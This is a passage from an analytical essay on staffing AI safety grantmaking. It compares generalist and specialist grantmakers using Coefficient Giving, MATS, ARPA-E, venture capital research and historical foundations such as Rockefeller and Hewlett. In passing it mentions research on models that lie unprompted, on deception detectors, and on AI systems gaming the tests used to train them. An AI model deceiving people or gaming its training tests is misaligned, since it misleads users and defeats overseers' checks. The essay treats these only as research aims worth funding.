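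Outlining a project means deciding what it should do that existing teams don't. For a new group working on lie detection, the outline might propose collecting examples of models lying without being told to. A generalist could write the pages on staffing and cost but would struggle to come up with that idea. Coefficient Giving lets less technical people help with this work, though. Its technical team takes on trainee grantmakers who research possible projects, interview outside experts and draft parts of calls for proposals. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a recruitment page for the trainee positions, rates a technical background as slightly less important for generalists. However, the trainees have four mentors, two of whom used to do research on AI models.

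Recruiting a founder is easier to separate from the rest. At Coefficient Giving, programme teams identify the gap, and recruiters then search for possible founders and hold screening calls. Muehlhauser says much of the success so far has come from finding people outside the staff's immediate networks, which professional recruiters are good at.

A famous founder makes this step even easier. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after their first conversation. A generalist could see that Tsimerman was a great mathematician, but it is harder to judge whether mathematicians can do much for AI safety. A funder that only began looking for advisers after that conversation would have had trouble judging this in 12 days.

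Once a founder has agreed, or an existing group wants to grow, the grantmaker can suggest what to do next. Hazell noticed that fellowships had a strong record in AI safety and suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, start one. The institute had already considered the idea, and Hazell's advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead, according to 80,000 Hours. Making the suggestion took knowledge of the field's organisations but little knowledge of machine learning.

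Jake Mendel, a former researcher on Coefficient Giving's technical team, gives a more technical example in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025). Jason Gross had asked for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. After several conversations with Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, Mendel gave them $1 million to attempt something much bigger. Gross and Agrawal founded Theorem, a company working on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software meets its specification. They say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. A generalist can tell any applicant to be more ambitious, but Mendel thought this subject deserved $1 million because formal verification might help stop AI systems from gaming the tests used to train them.

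A colleague commenting on Mendel's post said that without Mendel, the team would have made fewer and less useful grants for theory and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. By the colleague's account, Mendel wrote better descriptions of the research the team wanted, which drew better proposals, and suggested projects that the colleague wouldn't have thought of. Mendel could also evaluate proposals faster and defend a wider range of them. The colleague saw choosing better among proposals as the obvious benefit, but only one of several. Mendel and the colleague were both recruiting for technical jobs, so they had a reason to stress technical knowledge. Still, the colleague was admitting a weakness, and the comparison suggests that knowing one part of AI safety may not be enough to find gaps in another.

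Mendel shares work with generalists, but their roles are the reverse of those Green-Lowe proposes. On large grants, a generalist often takes over questions such as whether the organisation has a healthy board, which leaves Mendel more time to work out which research is promising. The specialist is there all week and can raise a technical question nobody else has noticed.

### What made the MATS grant succeed

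By contrast, the research training programme MATS grew out of a student side project. According to Coefficient Giving, students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) spotted the gap, outlined the project and founded it. The funder's role was to agree to support something small and unusual.

Alexander Berger, the funder's chief executive, dates the first $250,000 for MATS to 2019, but published grant records suggest a later start. Open Philanthropy recorded three grants totalling $195,000 for a two-month programme under the MATS name. According to its record for the second cohort, which received $1,008,127, the previous support came in November 2021. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* reproduces the record of an earlier grant, $210,000 in March 2021 for SERI's summer research fellowships. The Berkeley non-profit that later received the MATS money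 was also granted $250,000 in January 2019, but Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers* shows that this was for hiring engineers to work with a different research centre. It isn't clear whether Berger had another grant in mind.

The organisers of MATS had mostly run programmes. ARM Fund, a smaller funder that supported the second round, noted that Viktor Warlop and Oliver Zhang had worked on hackathons and summer research programmes for SERI. The technical knowledge came from Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who mentored the pilot's five participants. Asya Bergal explains in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that a Coefficient Giving team that works on increasing the supply of talent funds MATS among other projects.

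To see why MATS might be valuable, a grantmaker had to know that the field was short of researchers, that a good mentor could train several at once, and that Hubinger was a good mentor. Knowing how to test a lie detector wouldn't have helped much. A generalist who had spent six months talking to people in the field could probably have made this grant.

Technical knowledge mattered more as MATS grew. Ryan Kidd, who took part in the pilot and now co-directs MATS, told Jacob Haimes's podcast *Into AI Safety* why it had outlasted most of the projects that started around 2022. He gave some credit to conventional management, including a human resources department and a policy for keeping participants safe and supported, but thought the way MATS chose its mentors was probably more important. For the second round, Kidd largely picked researchers whose writing had impressed him or who were around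 the same offices. As MATS expanded, this came to seem an arbitrary way to influence a whole field's direction. He then set up a selection committee of experts whom Coefficient Giving consulted, or would have consulted, for its own grants.

In a recent round, 275 people applied to be MATS mentors and 30 advisers reviewed them. MATS accepted roughly the top 10% and rejected roughly the bottom 40%. It decided on the rest using other information, such as past participants' ratings of returning mentors, and reserved some places for unusual research directions. The mentors then chose the participants. Kidd calls this a "chain of trust", in which the organisers defer at each step to the people who know most about it.

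This is encouraging for the paired model, since MATS used part-time advisers for some of its most technical choices. But the people running the process weren't generalists. Kidd has a PhD in physics and had done some AI safety research. Daniel Filan, who ran mentor selection for about a year and a half, had studied for a PhD at an AI safety research centre. MATS and its mentors had the technical knowledge that the original funder could do without. Many other training projects funded in 2022 presumably looked just as promising and then disappeared, so MATS's success doesn't show how often a funder should expect such projects to succeed.

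### Program directors at ARPA-E

At ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, the same person chooses the research direction and the projects. A program director, usually a scientist or engineer on a term of about three years, identifies a technical area for the agency to enter, develops a program and recommends which proposals to fund. Outside reviewers score the proposals, but the director doesn't have to follow the scores.

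*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2018) used the agency's internal data on more than 1,200 proposals to compare the projects that directors chose with those the agency would have funded by following reviewers' average scores. Directors were more willing to back proposals that divided the reviewers, especially if at least one reviewer thought highly of the idea.

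For example, suppose three reviewers score one proposal 4, 4 and 3 out of 5, and another 5, 4 and 1. An agency that followed the averages, about 3.7 and 3.3, would fund the first. An ARPA-E director would be more interested in the second than its average suggests. This suits the agency's purpose because a project that might transform an energy technology will often seem like a bad idea to at least one reviewer.

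Goldstein and Kearney found no clear sign that projects with lower average scores produced less in the short run. The directors may have chosen well, or the scores may have carried so little information among proposals good enough to fund that a director could have ignored them and picked from those proposals at random without doing worse. Goldstein and Kearney couldn't observe what the rejected proposals would have produced, and a transformative energy technology may take much longer to appear than a paper or a patent.

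The study also can't show that directors needed their technical training, because it had no generalist directors to compare them with. A generalist could imitate them by funding any proposal that gets one top score, but a mediocre proposal can get one by chance. A director who knows the subject can read the hostile review and judge whether the reviewer has found a fatal flaw or merely dislikes the approach. A generalist would need another adviser to judge this, and would have to realise that the disagreement was worth pursuing. But technical training doesn't guarantee that overruling reviewers will help, as Ginther and Heggeness found at NIH.

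### Specialists and generalists in venture capital

Venture capitalists also look for founders, back them on thin evidence and advise them afterwards, and their results are easier to count. Paul Gompers, Anna Kovner and Josh Lerner, in *Specialization and Success* (2009), studied investments by more than 800 venture capital firms between 1975 and 2003. They divided the companies into nine broad industries and measured how concentrated each investor's and each firm's investments were. The measure adds up the squares of the shares in each industry:

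H = s₁² + s₂² + … + s₉².

An investor with eight investments in biotechnology and two in communications scores 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. One who spreads ten investments evenly over five industries scores 0.2. Gompers and colleagues broadly counted an investment as a success if the company went public or another company bought it.

Firms with more specialised investors were more successful. When the investors were specialists, it mattered much less whether the firm as a whole concentrated on a few industries. A large foundation could therefore cover many subjects without much loss, as long as each program officer stuck to one.

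Generalist firms did worse because they divided their money badly between industries and chose worse companies within each industry. The grantmaking equivalents are choosing the wrong research directions and the wrong projects within them. An adviser who scores proposals could help a funder choose better projects, but would do little to improve its choice of research directions.

But Gompers and colleagues couldn't assign investors to industries at random. An investor with a strong reputation in biotechnology may attract the best biotechnology founders, and would then do well even with average judgement. Safety researchers might likewise bring their best ideas to a grantmaker they respect. That would be an advantage of employing a specialist, but not evidence that the specialist has better judgement. Selling a company is also quite unlike producing useful safety research, because buyers put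 a price on the company within a few years.

The researchers also measured where people had invested, and didn't require them to have scientific training. An investor with a business degree and fifteen years of investing in biotechnology would count as a specialist. This evidence suggests that experience in the field is more useful than general investing experience, but it doesn't show that a grantmaker needs to have been a researcher. It may even support hiring a capable generalist, provided the foundation keeps that person on AI safety for years and accepts that their early choices may be poor.

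### What AI safety funders ask for

The OpenAI Foundation advertised in *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* (2026) for the founding grantmaker of a programme that funds independent testing, industry standards and safety research. The duties include identifying organisations that should exist and finding people to build them. The main criteria include at least three years' experience in AI safety, independent judgement about AI's risks and "deep, current fluency" in subjects such as evaluations and interpretability. Experience in grantmaking, venture capital or philanthropy appears under the heading "It would be great if you also have".

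A research record is also optional, and the three years in AI safety could have been spent making grants. So the foundation wanted someone who could follow and judge the research but did not require them to have done any. This is close to what Collins and Evans described as interactional expertise. A safety researcher who had never made a grant could meet all of the main criteria, while an officer from a conventional foundation who was new to AI would fall short on several.

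An advertisement shows what a funder thinks it needs, and the funder may be wrong. This job was also the first hire in a new programme, with few colleagues to make up for what the person didn't know. Larger teams can be more flexible about whom they hire. Muehlhauser says that several of the generalists on the governance team came straight from university or graduate school, and that within 18 months they had directed a lot of funding and contributed to strategy. They were evidently able to learn on the job, although most governance grants require less knowledge of machine learning than a lie detector project does.

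Even so, Coefficient Giving told applicants for its 2026 grantmaker and generalist jobs that the work was "increasingly proactive", and it tested generalists' ability to spot gaps before hiring them. A rejected applicant later posted the funder's email under Muehlhauser's appeal for grantmakers. According to the email, the candidates who stood out had meaningful previous exposure to AI safety, biosecurity or a nearby field, and had proposed projects that were plausibly important, neglected and feasible.

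### Whether experienced grantmakers can learn the field

People who favour hiring from conventional foundations argue that grantmaking skills transfer and that AI safety is quicker to learn. Someone who has run a health or climate programme has practised judging proposals on poor information, explaining decisions and managing a portfolio of grants. They lack context, such as who is working on what and which approaches have failed, but they can learn much of this by reading and talking to people. 80,000 Hours partly agrees. It thinks a grantmaker from a major foundation may be a strong candidate without a formal background in AI safety, but would still have to learn the basics.

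Berger's early work on housing shows where this can succeed. In the early and mid-2010s, many academics believed that zoning restrictions made American housing more expensive, but almost nobody was organising to change them. Berger, then the program officer for US policy, made small grants to new campaign groups and to a conference. According to Coefficient Giving's letter, these grants were enough to make it the largest funder of the young movement, which has since helped win major reforms in New York and California. Economists had already worked out what was wrong with zoning, so Berger didn't have to, and an alert generalist could see that the cause lacked campaigners.

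AI safety has gaps of this kind too, such as the shortage of trained researchers that MATS addressed. Gaps in technical research are harder to find because the experts often disagree about which problems matter. Another commenter on Mendel's post argued that most of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers didn't understand the hard parts of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, deeply enough. The commenter thought the funder could support work on those parts but mostly didn't, because too few of its staff could see why it might help. Others would say the funder was right to prefer experiments on current models. An experienced foundation officer new to the field would hear both opinions in the first month and might adopt the view of the people they had talked to most.

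How long a grantmaker needs to learn enough probably depends on their background. Warren Weaver moved from mathematics to funding biology at the Rockefeller Foundation, but he was already a scientist. Someone who has never designed an experiment would need longer, and Collins spent several years among physicists before he could join in their arguments.

Having less technical knowledge may occasionally be an advantage. Berger warns of a "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation thinks it has all the answers and treats its grantees almost like subcontractors. A specialist with a favourite research direction could easily fall into this trap, while a generalist has more reason to listen to grantees. But a generalist who has taken a plan from an adviser can be just as rigid, and may take longer to notice that the plan is failing.

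### How much evidence there is for active grantmaking

All of this would matter less if active grantmaking seldom worked, a possibility Aaron Scher raised in a July 2026 comment on Muehlhauser's post. Scher thought that AI safety had plenty of money but few strong applicants, so hiring more grantmakers to review applications wouldn't help much. The value of new staff would then depend mainly on whether they could create good projects. Scher expected this to be very hard, because most attempts to build up a field are, and had seen no evidence that justified confidence in it. Funding ordinary training and recruitment programmes might be a better use of the money.

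One commenter agreed that the situation was confusing but listed several possible successes, including ProEquip and some of the focused research organisations, which are temporary teams set up to solve a particular scientific problem. The commenter gave no results for any of them. Another commenter, who had done some work for an incubator, thought that founding one organisation oneself was usually more effective than getting other people to found two, because a vision is hard to pass on and talented people are often already doing something just as good.

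Coefficient Giving's staff are much more confident. Muehlhauser reports great success, and Berger says that many of the funder's best grants were possible only because staff had first recruited a founder or helped to build the organisation. The staff have seen private information that Scher hasn't, but Hazell admits that many of the most impressive cases are too sensitive to describe, so readers have to take this on trust. The public examples are also hard to assess. Theorem raised money at one of the highest valuations in its group at Y Combinator, a programme for new companies, but a high valuation reflects the profits investors expect and doesn't show that the grant made AI safer. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, was made in 2026, too recently to have shown much.

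If Scher is right, the paired model looks better, because funders would go back to reviewing applications and supporting training programmes, where a generalist with good advisers can do more of the job. If Coefficient Giving is right, advisers are least able to supply the most valuable part of the work. Coefficient Giving could help settle this by publishing a list of every project it has tried to create, including the searches that never found a founder, and comparing the projects that got started with organisations of the same age that had applied for funding. It could also record who first proposed each project and whether that person was a specialist or a generalist. Neither the ARPA-E study nor the venture capital study could make that comparison for AI safety.

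## How established foundations have staffed technical fields

Foundations funded science long before AI safety became a concern, and they have tried many ways of dividing the work between generalists and specialists. Histories and evaluations record who chose the direction, who judged the research and who managed the grants. They contain much less evidence about what would have happened under another arrangement, because a foundation rarely runs two side by side.

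### Carnegie and the National Research Council

In March 1919 the Carnegie Corporation, Andrew Carnegie's main foundation, announced a gift of $5 million to the National Research Council (NRC), which the US National Academy of Sciences had created during the First World War to organise research. According to National Academies Press' *The Research Council's Permanent Status and the Academy's New Home*, the gift provided a headquarters for the academy and the council, and a permanent endowment for the council. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Private Scholarly Institutes to Guide Government* explains that Carnegie's board wanted officials to have better advice without enlarging the government, so it funded expert bodies that the government could consult but not control.

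Carnegie needed hardly any scientific staff of its own for this. By the end of 1919 the council had about 80 committees, on subjects from road materials to nutrition, and their scientists proposed the projects. The chairman of the relevant division considered each proposal first. The council's chairman, secretary and treasurer then approved it, refused it or asked the scientists to wait.

But the council had decided to spend its own money mainly on running the committees and to help researchers look for grants elsewhere. A committee could identify a gap and be unable to fill it. The food and nutrition committee worked hard to plan a national institute but couldn't raise the money, partly because Stanford University had opened a food research institute and partly because the wartime shortages had ended. A panel of advisers on AI safety could also find gaps it couldn't fill if nobody with a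 budget had to respond to its ideas.

The Rockefeller Foundation also relied on the council at first. In April 1919 the foundation provided $500,000 for research fellowships in physics and chemistry, and Rockefeller money later paid for fellowships in medicine, biology and mathematics. Boards of scientists at the council picked the fellows. Sixty-two of the early fellows later became members of the National Academy, including the Nobel Prize winners Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence and Wendell Stanley. The boards chose people who already looked outstanding, so some of them would surely have done well anyway. Still, a foundation without scientists probably could not have picked a better list.

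### Warren Weaver at Rockefeller

For most of the 1920s, the Rockefeller boards avoided judging research projects. The historian Robert Kohler (1976), in *The Management of Science*, describes their policy of giving to the strongest universities to "make the peaks higher". Between 1923 and 1929, one board gave $16 million to the natural sciences, of which only 1.6% went directly to research. Of the money that board spent in the United States, 98% went to two institutions, which decided for themselves what their scientists would study.

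A generalist can do this kind of grantmaking fairly well, since strong universities are easier to identify than strong experiments. The boards' leaders were generalists. Wickliffe Rose had been a professor of philosophy, and Abraham Flexner had taught Greek. But by the early 1920s the organisations had grown so large that routine administrative and technical decisions "swamped" these men, who weren't equipped to make them (Kohler, *A Policy for the Advancement of Science*). Universities were also hiring away some of their best officers.

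By 1928, universities had become so rich that general gifts from Rockefeller no longer influenced them much. That year Raymond Fosdick, John D. Rockefeller Jr.'s lawyer, merged most of the Rockefeller boards into one foundation that would concentrate on research. The foundation now needed officers who could judge research proposals.

The Rockefeller Foundation's choice of director for natural sciences largely determined what it funded in that field. Herman Spoehr, a plant physiologist who became director in 1930, wanted to support the basic science behind agriculture and forestry, but he resigned within a year. Warren Weaver, a mathematician and physicist, became the next director in 1932, convinced that the long-range future of physical science lay in its application to biology. An AI safety funder would face a similar choice. A specialist in reading models' internal activity would probably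 build a quite different programme from a specialist in testing for dangerous abilities, and a generalist doing the hiring might not realise how much the appointment would determine what was funded.

Weaver was only partly a specialist. He had no training in biology and prepared for the job by studying on his own, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. At first he relied on Alan Gregg, who ran the medical sciences division, and on committees of the NRC. As he became more confident and better informed, he sought out scientists and chose projects himself. He considered setting up six more NRC committees, but only to survey their fields and suggest people and projects. Ed Morman, in his 1991 review of Kohler's book *Partners in Science*, notes that Weaver's division had no peer review of proposals.

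Weaver had hoped to rely on grants to institutions, with university committees dividing up the money. Kohler points out that such grants, like fellowships, didn't require a highly qualified staff. But the financial crisis of 1933 and 1934 forced the foundation to suspend the institutional grants. Weaver was left with grants for particular projects, typically about $6,700 a year for three years, and he had selected 39 by the end of 1934. One paid for biological experiments with heavy water, so someone at the foundation had to judge whether biologists were likely to learn anything from using it.

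The more specific a grant is, the more the funder has to know about the science. A foundation could give $600,000 to a good computer science department based on its reputation, but it would need to understand the research to fund the lie detector.

Weaver's lack of training in biology had advantages. Kohler thinks a biologist might have tried to build up one discipline, whereas Weaver thought in terms of large problems and looked for physicists and chemists who could help solve them. But when Fosdick asked outside experts to appraise the programme in 1934, Simon Flexner, who ran the Rockefeller Institute for medical research, found it "anomalous" for mathematicians and physicists to dominate research in biology and medicine. He also worried that officers "captivated by their own notions" would impose them on laboratories. Henry Dakin, another of the experts, wanted less planning of any kind.

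Fosdick, who had no scientific training, got little from the experts' reports because he thought they were mostly reopening arguments that the foundation had settled in 1928. He then asked David Edsall, the dean of Harvard Medical School, who consulted informed colleagues. Edsall advised supporting promising schemes, even expensive or risky ones, but not rushing into a comprehensive plan in the hope that money alone would bring results. Fosdick kept the programme and asked for more careful selection. That looks like a sensible way for a generalist to use an expert, but Edsall was a trustee who had supported Weaver's programme from the start, so Fosdick may have asked someone he expected to agree with him.

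The trustees above Weaver were mostly used to judging institutions and social policies, and now had to approve large sums for research they couldn't assess. Kohler says they had no way of knowing whether the officers had brought them the best proposals. Fosdick, who became president in 1936, encouraged officers and trustees to discuss difficult issues openly, and Weaver took every chance to explain his plans. Another committee of experts reviewed the programme in 1938 and enthusiastically approved of it. The foundation had a scientist working full time, generalists overseeing him, and outside experts checking the programme every few years, which is close to the reverse of the paired model.

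Weaver's division supported Theodor Svedberg's work on proteins, the use of isotopes in biochemistry, and George Beadle and Edward Tatum's gene experiments. Kohler credits the division with helping to produce a new generation of biochemists by the end of the 1930s. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, the foundation ended its molecular biology programme in 1951, after industry and public research had taken up the subject. Morman thinks Kohler was wise not to link Weaver's strategy directly to the advances in genetics that followed the description of DNA's double helix in 1953.

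Weaver also made mistakes. The programme paid for research on "mitogenic radiation", which dividing cells were supposed to emit. In 1936 he listed Dorothy Wrinch's work among the best evidence of the programme's deeper influence, but her theory of protein structure turned out to be wrong. That year he admitted that much of the money had paid for more research without significantly changing its nature or quality. Even in his own subject, he had believed that the new quantum mechanics would not last.

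### Medical research charities

Small medical charities are probably the closest working example of the paired model. The UK's Association of Medical Research Charities (AMRC) had 147 members funding research in 2025, and AMRC's *Medical research charities* (2026) puts their spending at £2.1 billion. A few very large charities, such as Wellcome and Cancer Research UK, account for much of this. Many of the others have a small staff that organises the grants and relies on outside scientists to judge them.

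The association requires this. AMRC's *Guidance on implementing the principles of peer review* (2016) tells every member to seek external review, whatever its size and however much expertise it has in house. So a charity that employs excellent scientists still can't rely on them alone. The association published updated principles in 2023–24, as AMRC's *Annual report and accounts 2023-2024* (2024) records. Orthopaedic Research UK, which funds research on bones and joints, lists all six in ORUK's *Expert review is the best way for health and medical research charities*:

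1. Proportionality. The amount of review should suit the size of the award, and the reviewers should have relevant expertise.
2. Independence. The charity takes advice from experts who are independent of its staff and trustees.
3. Diversity. The experts should have a variety of knowledge and experience. They can include doctors, people from industry and regulators, and members of the public where appropriate.
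4. Rotation. The charity changes its experts regularly.
5. Impartiality. It publishes a policy on conflicts of interest and follows it.
6. Transparency. It publishes its research strategy, its review process and the names of the experts involved.

A small charity can manage this by giving smaller projects less review. North West Cancer Research's *Peer Review Process*, for instance, lets a project skip one step of the procedure if it costs less than 5% of the charity's total research spending. If an AI safety funder that spent $10 million a year on research adopted that rule, the threshold would be $500,000 and the lie detector proposal would go through every step. If the funder spent $20 million, the threshold would be $1 million and the same proposal would get the shorter review.

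The association audits its members every five years. Heart Research UK, which passed in July 2026, had to give a review committee information on every stage of its funding process (Heart Research UK, 2026). An AI safety funder that uses part-time advisers could copy these audits fairly cheaply. Even an auditor who knew no machine learning could check whether the funder had relied on the same few friends to review every proposal for years.

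Nicola Perrin, the association's chief executive, calls membership a "kitemark of quality" in the Psoriasis Association's *Dedication to high-quality research* (2026). But the audit examines procedures, so a charity could follow all six principles and still fund mediocre research. According to the association's annual report for 2024–25 (AMRC, 2025), 93% of the members who answered a survey considered membership a badge of quality, but they were judging a badge they already hold. Comparing members wouldn't show what outside review adds either, because all of them have to use it. The studies of NIH and similar funders provide better evidence. They found that reviewers' scores carry some information but not much.

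The charities also avoid some of the harder parts of an AI safety funder's job. A psoriasis charity still needs a strategy, but its purpose has already ruled out most of the alternatives, so it doesn't have to decide whether psoriasis deserves money more than heart disease does. An AI safety funder has to choose between research directions itself.

The second advantage is that 72% of the research grants from AMRC charities go to UK universities. A university has a payroll, auditors and a legal department, and it will still exist if the lead researcher leaves. Three people starting a new organisation to study lie detection may have none of these. Funders in AI safety therefore spend more of their effort checking and strengthening organisations, so an experienced generalist can contribute more there than at a typical medical charity.

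### Hewlett's Cyber Initiative

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large general foundation, funded cybersecurity from 2014 until its planned exit at the end of 2023. It spent $163.6 million, nearly all of it on 344 grants. It aimed to build up a field of cyber policy, which for Hewlett included privacy, encryption and internet governance as well as computer security. There were experts in technology and experts in policy, but few people knew both subjects.

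Inside Philanthropy's *It's the One Big Foundation Taking on Cybersecurity Threats* describes Hewlett's cybersecurity initiative as one of several big bets that Larry Kramer made after becoming the foundation's president in 2012. Eli Sugarman, the program officer who managed it for several years, had a law degree and had worked on international security at the State Department, according to BSidesLV's *Eli Sugarman*. He therefore had experience in security policy but not a background in computer science.

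Hewlett's first large grants didn't require much technical judgement. It gave $15 million each to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford and Berkeley to train people in both technology and policy. Like the Rockefeller boards in the 1920s, Hewlett picked strong universities and left most of the academic choices to them. An outside evaluation published by the Hewlett Foundation (2018) found that these three grants made up about 70% of what the initiative had approved by then. From 2017 Hewlett also replaced many scattered think tank grants with fewer, larger and more flexible ones.

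The Hewlett Foundation did use something like the paired model to check its own progress. For a 2016 review, it hired the strategy consultants Camber Collective, who worked with input from cyber experts at Upturn.

The final evaluation, *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023) by the consultancy Informing Change, reports that the field had become stronger and better connected, that more students were enrolling in university programmes, and that grantees felt trusted. It also found that employers still had little demand for graduates with expertise in cyber policy, and that the division between technology and policy experts persisted. Some interviewees thought that Hewlett's large early grants had put off other funders, who may have concluded that their money wasn't needed.

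Informing Change ends its evaluation by encouraging other funders to enter the field, and says that they "need not possess deep technical expertise" to succeed. This is the plainest endorsement of generalist funders in any of these cases. It is believable for cyber policy because bringing engineers and lawyers together takes contacts, patience and money, and none of the problems in the evaluation seems to have come from a technical mistake.

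The endorsement is weaker evidence about technical research. Informing Change relied heavily on interviews with Hewlett's staff, grantees, consultants and fellow funders. These interviewees could say whether the foundation had been helpful, but they weren't checking whether anyone's experiment was sound. Grantees also had reasons to praise the foundation. One said that whatever the organisation had achieved "was all because of Hewlett". For the 2018 evaluation, Sugarman helped develop an early list of interviewees, although the interviews were confidential.

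In *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, the Hewlett Foundation called itself indispensable to building the field but admitted that this was difficult to prove. Interest in cybersecurity grew enormously over the initiative's ten years for reasons unrelated to grants. Hewlett concluded that it had both created interest in the field and benefited from interest that arose independently.

*Combatting Digital Disinformation*, an evaluation of a second Hewlett programme, found that the team had made uneven progress by its own measures, but that Hewlett had helped a network of scholars and funders to grow, largely because of the lead program officer's energy, skills and efforts. That fits the survey evidence that program officers at the same foundation can differ greatly.

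### Technologists at the Ford Foundation

In the late 2010s, the Ford Foundation brought technical knowledge into its existing teams by employing technologists, called technology fellows, to work alongside program officers on causes such as racial justice. One of them, the security researcher Matt Mitchell, worked with the team that gave organisations long-term, flexible support, and helped grantees protect themselves from digital attacks.

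This arrangement addresses one weakness of the paired model, that a generalist may not recognise a technical question. A technologist who sits in the team's meetings can point it out.

Ford's fellows mostly helped colleagues see how technology affected causes the foundation already supported. Judging new machine-learning research is a different job, and one technologist can't be an expert in all of it. The fellows' influence is also hard to measure, because good advice results in a better grant made by somebody else. Program officers could presumably ignore the advice, too.

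### Where AI safety differs

| Arrangement | Who chose the direction | Who judged the research | Who ran the grants | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie and the NRC | Committees of scientists | The council's scientists | The council's officers | A large network of committees that had to raise money for many of their plans |
| Rockefeller under Weaver | Weaver, within limits set by the trustees | Weaver and his staff, with some outside advice | Weaver's division | New methods and researchers in biology, and some dead ends |
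| Small medical charities | The charity's purpose and research strategy | Outside reviewers and committees | Charity staff | Regular grants, but little evidence on how much review improves them |
| Hewlett's Cyber Initiative | The president and program staff | Largely the universities and think tanks | Program staff | A larger policy field, according to the people in it |
| Ford's technology fellows | Program teams | Program teams, with a technologist's help | Program officers | Effects that are hard to separate from the teams' other work |

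In most of these cases, the generalists could rely on institutions that had already done much of the screening. Universities had decided whom to hire, and scientists in established fields had agreed on what a competent experiment looked like. Weaver, who worked in a less settled area between disciplines, came closest to judging projects on his own.

Medical charities also benefit from the size of their field. AMRC members alone helped pay the salaries of more than 27,000 researchers in 2025, so even a charity for a fairly rare disease can usually find independent reviewers. Suppose an AI safety funder received 40 proposals a year, wanted three outside reviews of each and asked no reviewer for more than four. It would need 30 reviewers, or 70 over five years if it replaced a third of them every year and nobody came back. A cancer charity could find 70 suitable people without much trouble,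 but a funder of lie detectors for AI models might struggle to find 30, particularly after excluding applicants and anyone who had worked with them.

The shortage is less severe for some kinds of safety research than for others. Machine learning is a large field, and many university researchers who have never worked on safety could tell whether a lie detector had learned to recognise the instruction to lie. Far fewer could judge whether a working detector would make advanced AI systems safer. A funder could use the medical charities' rules for the first question, but would have only a small, closely connected group to ask about the second. Many of the best-informed people work for AI companies and may not be free to discuss what they know or to review work that competes with their own.

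These foundations also had more time. Hewlett planned its initiative over a decade, and Weaver's programme ran for 19 years from 1932. Weaver could spend his first few years learning biology from colleagues and committees because biology in 1936 was still much like biology in 1932. If a generalist spent four years learning about language models, many of the methods and most of the models would change in that time.

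The foundations that people write about are also not a fair sample. Kohler began working in the Rockefeller archives in 1974, when they had just opened. Hewlett commissioned the evaluations of its own programme, as well as a history of the field. Medical charities announce that they have passed their audits, but a charity that failed would have little reason to publish the result. If a foundation put a generalist in charge of a technical subject and wasted $20 million, or hired a respected scientist whose approach failed, there may be no public record of it. These cases therefore show that several arrangements can work, but not how often each one does.

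### Humanity AI and foundations' knowledge of AI

Conventional foundations are now spending more on AI, though mainly on its effects on society. In October 2025 ten of them, including Ford, the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years. Some of the money goes through a pooled fund, and the foundations give the rest directly. The priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security.

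Technical safety research isn't one of the five priorities, although some of it might count as security. If the members spent the money evenly across the priorities and over the five years, security would receive $20 million a year. Even if all of that went to technical safety research, which is very unlikely, it would be about an eighth of what Coefficient Giving's technical team gave in 2025. Among the large general funders of science, Schmidt Sciences does much more for this research through its calls for proposals.

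Most of Humanity AI's priorities suit experienced foundation staff. Someone who has funded labour groups for ten years can probably judge a project on how AI affects warehouse workers, with some help on the technology. If the fund did decide to support technical research, pooling would let ten foundations share one team of specialists that none of them might want to employ alone, though they would also share that team's blind spots.

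Surveys of foundations' experience with AI don't reveal much about whether their staff could judge AI safety research. The Center for Effective Philanthropy surveyed foundations and non-profits in 2025 and found that most of them were already using AI, but that few foundations were helping their grantees to use it. A program officer may use a language model to summarise proposals and still not know how to test a model for deception. A foundation's AI policy, which usually covers matters such as confidential data, wouldn't help that officer choose between two methods of detecting deception. An AI safety funder that hired from conventional foundations would have to assess each candidate's technical knowledge itself.

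## AI safety funds that separate administration from technical judgement

Some AI safety programmes already let one group run the grant process and another judge the research. The AI Safety Fund came closest to the paired model, because AI companies and philanthropists paid for it and hired an outside non-profit to administer it. Most of the other programmes have scientists among their full-time staff. Part-timers who know the field made the decisions at the Long-Term Future Fund and make recommendations to donors at the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

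| Programme | Who administers it | Who judges the science | Who decides | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Meridian Institute, then the Frontier Model Forum | Unnamed evaluators, with an advisory committee | Apparently the administrator | $9.2m in 23 awards |
| Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme | Its own staff | Staff and outside reviewers | Schmidt Sciences | $10m for its first 27 projects |
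| Alignment Project | UK AI Security Institute | The institute's researchers, then an independent panel | A selection board | £27m for 60 projects |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | US National Science Foundation | Outside scientists | The agency's staff | About $20m planned |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Operations staff | Part-time fund managers | The same managers | Tens of millions of dollars |
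| Survival and Flourishing Fund | A small organising team | Temporary recommenders | Donors | About $152m, including other causes |

### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Together with four philanthropic backers, they committed more than $10 million, mainly for independent research on testing AI models for dangerous abilities. The Meridian Institute, a US non-profit with no particular background in machine learning, would run the fund. Meridian would have an advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience, according to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*.

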